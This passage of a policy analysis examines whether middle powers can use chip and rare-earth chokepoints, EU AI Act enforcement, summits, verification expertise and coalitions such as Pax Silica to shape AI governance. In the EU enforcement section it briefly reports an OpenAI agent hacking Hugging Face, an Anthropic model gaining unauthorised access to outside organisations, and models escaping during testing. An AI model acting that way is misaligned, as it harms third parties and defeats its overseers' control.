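Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test a new part before using it, which can take months. Honda stopped production in Mexico and estimated that the shortage would cost it about ¥150 billion ($1 billion). China began to allow exports again in early November, after a truce with the United States. The Dutch government backed down within two months, suspending its order on 19 November, though a court's separate suspension of Nexperia's chief executive remained in place.

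Packaging ordinary chips gave China leverage because customers held small stocks and couldn't switch suppliers quickly, even though this work would score badly on the complexity measure that Balland and colleagues use to identify valuable specialities. ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage because the country was already withholding the company's best machines from China at the request of the US, so it couldn't use them as a new threat.

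#### China and the United States, 2025

In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into motors, missiles and hard drives. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan.

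In May the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent. In July it lifted a weeks-old ban on selling chip-design software to China. China announced much broader rare-earth controls in October, then suspended them for a year in return for American concessions, including the suspension of a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States clearly changed decisions because of the rare-earth shortage, but its tariffs were also hurting American importers, so the shortage doesn't fully explain its concessions.

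Substitutes appeared slowly. The Pentagon put $400 million into the American producer MP Materials in July 2025, but the large magnet factory the deal supports was not due to open until 2028. China's own magnet makers lost sales in the meantime, but its government could wait as long as it could bear those losses.

China met all of Dylan's conditions in the rare-earth dispute. Japan met the replacement condition for hydrogen fluoride only briefly, and South Korea could tolerate the cost of waiting. But only Japan's case involves a middle power using its own chokepoint, and its target was another middle power, so none of the three cases shows a middle power forcing a great power to change course.

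### Are chokepoints still worth having?

A chokepoint may be worth its cost because it could prove useful later, even if it did little for the Dutch in 2022. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future they examined, partly because the United States may be reluctant to cut off a country that holds one.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) makes a more cautious case. It proposes that leaders judge a technology they control by how exposed other countries are to it, how much it matters to those countries, and how hard it would be for them to replace. ASML scores very highly on all three. But the paper accepts most of Dylan's objections, agreeing that the Netherlands relies on American security guarantees and that ASML has so few leading customers that losing one could ruin it. It adds that threats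 encourage buyers to develop substitutes, and that the Dutch government can't simply tell a private company to join a geopolitical contest. It therefore advises countries to keep such leverage inside alliances and use it as a deterrent rather than a regular weapon.

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) are more confident than Dylan that ASML gives Europe "great leverage". They consider what Europe could use in a legal contest over chips, while Dylan looked for an American decision that this leverage had changed. Both could be right, since a country can have great leverage and good reasons never to use it.

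So there is little dispute about how hard ASML is to replace, but there is disagreement over whether leverage that failed to win concessions in ordinary diplomacy could deter something much worse. Deterrence might be easier in one respect. In the numerical example, the threat failed because the great power could inflict a further loss of 40. If it had already inflicted that loss by cutting off the middle power's access to AI, the middle power would lose only another 10 by imposing an embargo, and the great power would have reason to believe the threat. But this works only if the great power has little else to withdraw, and the United States could still use tariffs, finance and military support as pressure.

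Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because governments don't announce the sanctions they decide against. Dylan's interviews with officials are valuable because they covered a measure that the United States had considered and delayed. The officials didn't mention fear of the Dutch. ASML also didn't spare the Netherlands from the June 2026 cut-off, though that ban was too brief and general to be a good test of deterrence.

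More powerful AI would make an interruption in chip supplies more damaging, which strengthens the case for chokepoints, but it would also make it more damaging to lose access to the models. A middle power gains from this only if its suppliers, customers and own preparations let it hold out longer than the great power.

Farrell, who helped develop the theory of chokepoints, now worries that governments count the chokepoints they hold without asking what happens when everyone builds them. Each country's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe, so they do the same. Every threat also gives buyers a reason to pay for a second supplier that would otherwise cost too much, as happened to Japan's chemical companies.

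## Do these niches give middle powers a say in global AI rules?

A country can influence AI rules without threatening to withhold anything. It can instead rely on a large market, experts other governments lack, a good place to meet, or the trust of both sides in a dispute. Governments tend to count any signed declaration as influence, so it helps to check what changed as a result. The table lists four kinds of influence, roughly from easiest to hardest.

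| Kind of influence | What would show it | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Governments discuss a problem they would otherwise have ignored | Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park |
| Shaping texts and standards | Others adopt a country's wording, definitions or technical design | Scandinavian seismologists and the nuclear test ban |
| Changing what companies do | A developer tests, discloses, delays or alters something | The EU's rules for general-purpose models |
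| Changing what great powers do | Washington or Beijing accepts a limit or drops a policy | No clear case in AI |

### How EU law reaches American developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that trains a model in Texas must comply with the act to offer it to the EU's roughly 450 million people, even though the EU has no authority over the training run itself. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

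A code of practice finished in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

For the first year, the European Commission could only ask AI developers to cooperate. The Commission says its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to compel developers to cooperate, fine them, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

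This is influence over companies, though it is hard to say how much. American developers now answer a foreign regulator's questions about their most advanced models. But several of them had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and California has required such frameworks since January 2026.

The first serious test began within weeks, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about that summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews report (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI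 Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption covers such escapes, the EU will have little authority over the stage at which these accidents happened.

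### What did American pressure change?

American diplomats lobbied against the code while experts were still drafting it. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible target. The Commission still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. It has not yet fined a developer under them, so nobody knows whether it would risk new tariffs to impose a fine.

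In 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year to August 2028. Much of the pressure for the delay came from within Europe, so it was not simply a concession to Washington. More than 40 companies, including ASML and Mistral, had asked for a pause in July 2025, and the technical standards that firms needed to comply were late. The amendment also left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which American companies had most reason to dislike.

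Companies can also respond to a law by leaving the market. The FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* reports that OpenEvidence, an American medical AI service, withdrew from the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk. The institute has ties to investors and favours lighter rules, and one withdrawal doesn't establish a trend. OpenEvidence can also give up its European business more easily than OpenAI or Google can.

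### Do EU rules spread to other countries?

EU policymakers expected other governments to copy the EU's AI Act, and the Council of the EU said it could set "a global standard", according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. They were thinking of the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt their databases to comply with that law and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere.

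AI may not work the same way. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only Europeans the full paperwork, which costs little because most of the expense is in the model. An opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that follows them for Europe follows them for everyone. Each argument is probably right about some duties. A developer can give a risk report only to European regulators, but a model trained to refuse help with a biological weapon will also refuse in Brazil unless the developer pays to build a second version.

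Other governments have borrowed only parts of the EU's AI act. Outside South Korea, they have adopted its idea of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's bill follows the EU act closely, but academics, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and two Chilean experts did not expect it to advance in its present form.

Schwab and colleagues read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from their twenty jurisdictions. They found 382 provisions on assessing, testing, prohibiting or reporting the dangers of general-purpose AI. Only 85, or 22 per cent, are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

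Very few of the binding rules apply to the company that built the model. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and two of those apply to developers, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The study's summary lists only the EU, but its detailed count includes Article 30 of South Korea's AI law.) South Korea's law also has a special class for the most powerful models, limited to those that took more than 10^26 operations to train and meet two other conditions. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, so they would fall outside this class regardless of their capabilities.

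The countries also tend to ban uses of AI rather than abilities. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what someone does with a system and 24 what a system can do. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns hacking. A government can test for an ability before a system is released, but it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it and the breach has been noticed. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect a breach.

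Schwab and colleagues studied what documents require rather than what people do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may be stricter than its lack of binding law suggests. The researchers also drew their categories partly from the EU act, which helps the EU score well.

### Is regulation a waste of influence?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't steer frontier development and should stop trying. He expects that when a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will ask the US government for help and the EU will back down. In his view, regulating foreign companies through market access works best the first time, when officials can settle the details before politicians notice, and AI is now too prominent for that. He also thinks these efforts have made Americans more hostile to AI safety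 in general, because opponents can call it a European import.

Leicht weakens his case by conceding that the code's safety and security chapter is a very effective tool for implementing the act, although he questions how much the openness it brings adds to Californian law. But California's law could change, and another regulator with access to information is useful if an American government becomes less interested in safety.

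His prediction about enforcement is harder to dismiss. The AI Office has asked awkward questions since he wrote in January 2026, which is more than he seemed to expect, but asking questions commits it to little. A large fine or an order to change a model would be evidence against his prediction, while a quiet settlement after an American threat would support it.

He recommends that middle powers concentrate on how people use AI within their borders and on protection against misuse. Schwab and colleagues point out that most middle powers already do this. Their rules mostly bind hospitals, banks, online platforms and public bodies, which these governments can regulate without resistance.

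### Where does expertise enter the rules?

Britain's AI Security Institute gave other governments an example to follow. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of such institutes, which does not include China. Its members compare methods and test the same models together. These tests have shown that small differences in set-up can change a result, which matters if two regulators are ever to accept each other's findings.

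US preferences carry weight in global AI rules. The United States removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The *International AI Safety Report* has had a wider audience. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley in 2023, and the British institute provides its secretariat. About 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers. It summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rivals to take part. Schwab and colleagues used it to define loss of control, so it has at least given legal scholars some vocabulary. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

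Technical standards could have more legal force than the code. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, while following the code only helps it make its case. Nobody has yet produced such a standard for general-purpose models. Experts from middle powers can help write one, as can experts from the companies.

Testers' ideas seem to reach official texts. Human uplift testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. Schwab and colleagues found it in only two documents, the British institute's 2024 approach to evaluations and the EU code. The EU may have taken the idea from Britain, or both may have taken it from the companies, which were also running such tests. The EU also gets some of its expertise from the United States, where its AI Office has hired METR, a Californian non-profit,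 to help with methods for assessing loss of control.

### What did the summits deliver?

Summits are good at setting the agenda. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain got 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Few governments had officially discussed that risk a year earlier.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had more effect on what companies did. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. No law required this, and the companies set their own limits, but the deadline probably made them act sooner.

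At the Paris summit, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. At New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with access, skills and development and required almost nothing of the United States. An American official told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

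As the AI summits grew to include more participants, their commitments became vaguer. Still, India succeeded in its aim of including countries that care more about getting AI than about restraining it. But giving poor countries access to models is a separate problem from requiring rich companies to test them, and progress on one does little for the other.

The United Nations has more members but less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Middle powers can therefore create institutions over American objections, but they can't make American companies cooperate with those institutions.

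The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. With weeks left, they have not done so. This fits Leicht's expectation that the UN would not achieve much against a major power's wishes, which has been right so far.

One binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024, and eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it. The treaty exempts national security, and Schwab and colleagues found that it creates no specific duties for general-purpose models, so frontier developers could carry on as before.

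### Can a country profit from being in between?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more hopeful theory. Even developers only partly understand their models, and the United States and China can't easily check each other's claims. Both may therefore need certificates, audits and common procedures from somebody they trust. Tran argues that "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both sides, can supply these and gain influence in three ways:

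- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and it won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying equipment to their Chinese factories.
- Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different partners on different subjects and publishes testing frameworks that fit several countries' rules.
- India translates between camps. As host of the G20 in 2023 it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

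The three cases show different kinds of influence. India set an agenda and Singapore shaped texts. Only South Korea obtained a decision from a great power, and Tran acknowledges that the waivers depended on American discretion. Washington announced in August 2025 that it was ending them, and later replaced them with licences that it has to renew each year. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden administration's chip rule as a gain, but seventeen other countries had the same status and the rule never took practical effect.

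Singapore's reputation as a trusted author of testing guides has evidently not protected it either. Its chip buyers are among those who now need American licences under the rule of November 2026.

The study's main weakness is that it never shows the United States or China relying on a third country's certificate and changing its own behaviour, although its theory depends on this step. Tran is careful to call the paper an initial exploration of three selected cases, and doesn't claim that central countries necessarily gain leverage or that they acted on a deliberate plan.

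How much room brokers have also depends on the great powers. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that middle powers could balance between the United States and China if both mainly wanted to sell AI, but would have to choose a patron if both came to treat it as a weapon. That choice may be getting closer. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. The draft State Department letter that Brookings describes would make it much harder to belong to both. If the department sends it, Kazakhstan will be a better test of Tran's theory than any of the three original cases.

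### How seismologists shaped the nuclear test ban

Scientists from middle powers have helped write the technical part of an arms-control treaty before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

Seismology could answer much of that question from abroad. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. The size of the signal also reveals the size of the bomb. For one Soviet test site, the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal and two colleagues estimated:

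magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton test there would register at about 4.5 and a 150-kiloton test at about 6.1.

Sweden and Norway had hard rock with little seismic noise and were fairly close to Soviet territory. Sweden, which was neutral, built its own observatory at Hagfors. The United States paid for a larger array in Norway, NORSAR, so even this expertise depended partly on a great power.

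In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Swedes chaired it and Ringdal was its scientific secretary. Because the group's mandate was technical, the superpowers' scientists could work on a monitoring system without their governments promising to ban anything. In 1978 the group proposed a worldwide network of about 50 stations. It tested data exchange in 1984 and 1991, and began a full-scale trial in 1995.

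Meanwhile, talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended in 1980, and negotiations on a complete ban did not begin until 1994, after Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. By then the experts had a working design for a seismic monitoring system. Their last trial became the basis of the system in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations.

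Middle powers' expertise shaped the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a great deal once the great powers wanted a treaty. It also made it harder for the great powers to claim that a ban couldn't be verified. But it didn't make them want one, and they kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them. Several nuclear powers insisted that the treaty take effect only after 44 named countries had ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force. Its monitoring stations work anyway, and they detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

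Diplomacy helped too. When India blocked the text in Geneva, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three.

### Would limits on AI need a similar group?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Under any agreed limit, each side would need a way to know that the other was complying, which is the same problem the seismologists faced.

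The biggest difference between monitoring nuclear tests and monitoring AI training is how much can be detected from a distance. Sweden can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion abroad without the tester's cooperation, but a training run sends out no such signal. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and its power supply, though they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

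Inspectors would also struggle to catch training runs in progress. On the hardware assumptions used earlier for frontier training, a one-gigawatt site with half a million chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 56 hours, or 0.6 per cent of a year. A site with 10,000 chips would need almost four months, but there are many more sites of that size to watch. Inspectors who visited once a year would probably miss both runs. They would need continuous records from the chips, and therefore the consent of whoever operates them.

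Counting operations would also measure the wrong thing, because a model's ability depends heavily on its developer's methods, whereas seismic magnitude rises predictably with the size of a bomb. A useful limit might have to refer to what a model can do. The evaluation institutes have relevant skills, but Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that sets a threshold of ability in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

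Researchers are developing hardware and cryptographic methods that could confirm how much computing a developer used without revealing the model. Middle powers could test these methods now, as the seismologists tested their network long before there was a treaty. Norway, Japan and Britain, for example, could each declare some training runs in their own data centres and hide others for the rest of the group to find. They wouldn't need a frontier model, or any permission from Washington beyond what they already need for the chips.

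The existing network of institutes is poorly suited to host such a group because China isn't a member. The Soviet government took the seismologists' work seriously partly because Soviet scientists had done some of it. Singapore would be a more promising host, since it has already brought Chinese and American researchers together to discuss safety research.

Even a good design might go unused. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by inspecting each other, without Sweden's help. Washington and Beijing could likewise inspect each other's data centres, especially since American and Chinese companies own most of the large ones. A middle-power group would have a stronger claim to take part if the limits also covered data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Japan. It would also have to work faster than the seismologists, who first met eighteen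 years before treaty negotiations began.

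## What can middle powers gain by acting together?

In the embargo example, a middle power acting alone would lose 50 to win a concession worth 25, mostly because the great power could retaliate. Allies could change those numbers, buy AI together, and help each other through a cut-off. Governments have signed many joint declarations on AI since late 2025, but few oblige anyone to do anything, and the United States leads the largest group.

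### What is there to pool?

Governments spend far more buying goods and services than investing in AI. Brookings puts purchases by public bodies in the EU at about €2 trillion a year, while the tender for the EU's AI gigafactories offers at most €10 billion of public money. Moving 1 per cent of those purchases to suppliers inside a coalition would give the suppliers €20 billion a year, and they could borrow against the contracts. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit binding shares of their spending in fields such as telecoms, defence and robotics, and let each other's companies bid. World trade rules limit discrimination against suppliers outside the coalition, but include security exceptions.

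Governments could also buy American models as a group. A developer would probably offer better terms to ten countries than to one, and would lose more by breaking the contract. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ended access, and no contract with Anthropic would have bound the department.

Joint buying can be slow, too. The EU paid less per dose than the United States for Pfizer's Covid vaccine, but it started buying later. By the end of March 2021 little more than a tenth of its people had received a first dose, compared with nearly half in Britain, which bought alone. Production problems and slower approvals explain part of that gap.

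Testing is easier to share. Ten countries could set up a joint institute with the same budget as Britain's AI Security Institute for less than £7 million a year each. A developer that refused to work with the joint institute would displease all ten governments, so it would have more reason to cooperate than if one country had asked alone.

If Washington cut off a single country, its allies could run open-weight models for it in their own data centres. This would be cheap and wouldn't require a confrontation. It would help much less after a general order like the one on 12 June, because no ally would have spare access to share.

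Chip production needs every input, so once ASML's machines are missing, withholding Japanese photoresist as well does little extra damage. But allies with different chokepoints can agree not to replace each other's withheld exports. Japan, for example, could agree to stop Nikon from selling older lithography machines in ASML's place. Acting together also makes retaliation more expensive. Suppose punishing one country costs the great power 6 in lost sales. Punishing five would cost it 30, as much as it loses from the embargo, so its threat to retaliate becomes harder to believe. If it retaliated anyway, each ally would still lose 50.

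Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It hopes that making the mutual dependence more visible will encourage restraint. The Dutch negotiations give some reason to doubt this, since American officials knew how much the US needed ASML and still didn't worry about Dutch retaliation.

### Why would a member make a private deal?

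Suppose Washington restricts AI access for two middle powers that each hold a chokepoint. Each can insist on bargaining jointly or make a private deal. The table gives invented gains for each combination of choices, with the first country's gain listed first.

| | Second country holds out | Second country makes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds out | 6 and 6 | −3 and 8 |
| First country makes a deal | 8 and −3 | 2 and 2 |

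If both countries hold out, each gets 6, compared with 2 if both make separate deals. But each country does better with a separate deal whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other holds out, and 2 instead of losing 3 if the other has already made a deal. Both therefore make separate deals and get 2 each.

This can change if a country that makes a private deal loses access to shared computers and contracts. If that loss is worth 3, deserting a loyal partner brings the country only 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by holding out. It will still desert if it expects its partner to, because it would lose 1 by deserting and 3 by holding out alone. Once the loss from leaving exceeds 5, holding out is better whatever the partner does.

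The prospect of future disputes also discourages desertion. A deserter gains 2 today but loses 4 in every later dispute if its partner never trusts it again, so even one more dispute makes desertion a mistake. But a minister facing an election may not care about the next dispute, and Washington can always improve its offer. It only has to win over the member whose chokepoint it needs most, which may take smaller concessions than satisfying the whole group.

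Brookings proposes rules to discourage members from leaving the group. Members would get access to shared computing, models and public contracts in return for contributing, and lose that access if they stopped. Major decisions about allocating resources would need a supermajority, so no single government could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, as long as they didn't divert shared assets or weaken the group's security.

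Brookings proposes that a few governments and companies start by investing in Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 backers that is developing models for robots and factories. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could stop it from expanding. Brookings therefore suggests a joint reserve of chips. At $95,000 per installed chip, the figure used earlier, a reserve of 10,000 would cost ten countries $95 million each, and they would have to replace the chips every few years.

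### Pax Silica

The largest existing group is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure and reduce dependence on China. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories (Kertai, 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*).

Members of Pax Silica promise to coordinate investment and protect sensitive technologies, according to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). They also get "concierge" help in buying American AI products. But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that will export American AI. The terms are therefore better for countries that want to buy AI than for those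 that want to sell it.

The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, after France had opposed the move. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The European Commission confirmed that the declaration was political and had no legal force. American officials announced the new members on 25 June, according to *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (Jewish Insider, 2026). By then, Europeans had been without Fable for 13 days.

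The Carnegie Endowment reports that some observers see the group as a club that could enforce chokepoints in chip supply. Its members include the home countries of ASML, Zeiss, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix, so it already has many of the supply-chain positions a middle-power coalition would want. But the United States leads the group, and the main target is China.

On 15 November ten members, including the United States, also signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but creates no treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

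Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments had objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. The Financial Times nevertheless expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The initiative has also met popular resistance in the Philippines, where tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026).

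Membership has given little protection from American controls. Britain, Japan and South Korea were founding members, and the June order covered them too. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the new American rule on chip exports to Singapore and other countries. The Netherlands joined in June and was still opposing the MATCH Act in December.

Pax Silica could also hinder an independent coalition. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" doesn't mention China, and Brookings points out that it could therefore also apply to a joint effort by Europe and Japan.

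### What have middle powers arranged among themselves?

Canada and the EU have gone furthest in working together. At their Montreal summit on 30 October 2026, Canada became the 39th state in EuroHPC, through which European governments buy and run supercomputers together (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and companies can now get access to JUPITER, a German supercomputer.

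Canada and the EU also finished negotiating a digital trade agreement. But they still have to negotiate Canada's entry into the next EU research programme and decide what its proposed status as the EU's first "associate member" would mean, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026).

JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a twentieth of the number on a one-gigawatt site. Loupia (2026) notes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that even together, Canada and the EU can't match the giant American data centres. The arrangement will help university research far more than it will help a company trying to reach the frontier.

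Before the summit, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged the two sides to outline a Middle Power Charter for defending their independence and cooperating on essential technologies. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposes adding an AI alliance with shared computing and common technical rules, so that customers could move between trusted providers. Each country would keep enough capacity at home to carry on if the alliance collapsed.

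Both ideas came from outside government. The leaders launched an "Alliance for the Future" and, in the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), promised to work together on cloud services, computing, data and models.

Canada also has other partners. It signed a declaration of intent on AI with Germany in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026) and issued joint statements with Norway and Finland. The partnership with Germany has since led to funding for LawZero.

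Britain's coordination is strongest in testing and safety research, through the network of institutes and the Alignment Project. It joined EuroHPC in 2024, but only for research projects. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. This is plausible for AI attacks, because a warning from one country can protect the others and nobody has to give up sales to share it.

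Cooperation between the Gulf and Europe consists mostly of investment, such as the Emirati plans for data centres in France and Germany. In October 2026 Oman and Britain signed a deal for the British-founded company Yamna to build a data centre in Salalah, with more than $1.3 billion planned for the first phase, according to AGSI. An investor has a good reason to keep a data centre running, but no duty to side with the host country in a dispute with the United States.

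### Two European precedents

Europe has twice paid for an alternative to a dominant American technology. In the 1960s American companies sold most of the world's airliners, and no European manufacturer could afford to compete alone. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the Airbus A300 together. The British government had pulled out a few weeks earlier because it doubted the plane would sell, but a British company stayed to make the wings.

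The A300 entered service in 1974 and later went 16 months without a new order. Airbus survived because its governments lent it development money that it would repay from sales. Britain rejoined in 1979. In 2003, 33 years after its founding, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time. The World Trade Organization found that about $18 billion of the financing broke its subsidy rules, and in 2019 it let the United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

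Galileo was meant to end Europe's dependence on American satellite navigation. The Commission proposed it in 1999, expected it to start in 2008, and put the cost at a little over €3 billion, much of it from private companies. Talks with the companies collapsed in 2007, so taxpayers took over the funding. The first services began in December 2016, and by 2020 the EU had spent more than €10 billion. Galileo is now at least as accurate as civilian GPS, and billions of phones can use it.

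The United States objected to Galileo too. In December 2001 its deputy defence secretary warned European ministers that the planned signals could interfere with military GPS. The Europeans went ahead but agreed in 2004 to change one of the signals, so that American forces could jam Galileo without jamming their own system. Galileo is probably the best evidence that American allies can build a substitute for an American system against Washington's wishes, though they had to compromise and it took about 17 years.

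Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to the system's encrypted government service when it left the EU. It spent tens of millions of pounds planning its own system and gave up in 2020. Few members would leave a coalition lightly if they faced similar losses.

Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilot projects. Airbus had capital, binding orders and a company responsible for delivering planes. Gaia-X had little money and no single party responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a European rival to the American cloud companies. Most of the AI declarations of 2025 and 2026 resemble Gaia-X more than Airbus.

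Speed is the main problem with applying either success to AI. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, so Galileo could open eight years late and still be useful, but a model eight years late would be worthless. Leicht's $500 billion frontier company would have to do what Airbus did, but in about two years. Both precedents are more encouraging for things that age slowly, such as power supplies, industrial data and long-term purchasing agreements.

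### How far could a coalition go?

Coalition members would want different things. Dutch and South Korean companies earn a lot from the American AI boom, while Canada mainly wants secure access to models. An embargo would require ASML and SK Hynix to give up sales to benefit other countries, which would have to compensate them. Japan and South Korea would also have to share technology only a few years after their dispute over chip materials.

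The most useful members also rely on the United States for their defence. Washington could threaten to withdraw some of that protection, which shared computing could not replace.

A coalition might also take too long to decide. Since December 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it retaliate jointly when another country uses trade to coerce a member. The Commission normally gets up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. The June 2026 cut-off lasted 19 days. A coalition would need to agree on its response in advance, as military allies do.

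Even a quick and united coalition might be unable to slow an AI race between the superpowers. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (December 2025), by Alex Amadori and three co-authors, examines what happens if AI could soon give one country an overwhelming military advantage and no international agreement prevents its development. In this scenario, the superpowers race until one of them becomes dominant, a major war breaks out, or humans lose control of AI. Middle powers can't compete or stop the race by unilateral pressure, so their safety depends on other countries' choices.

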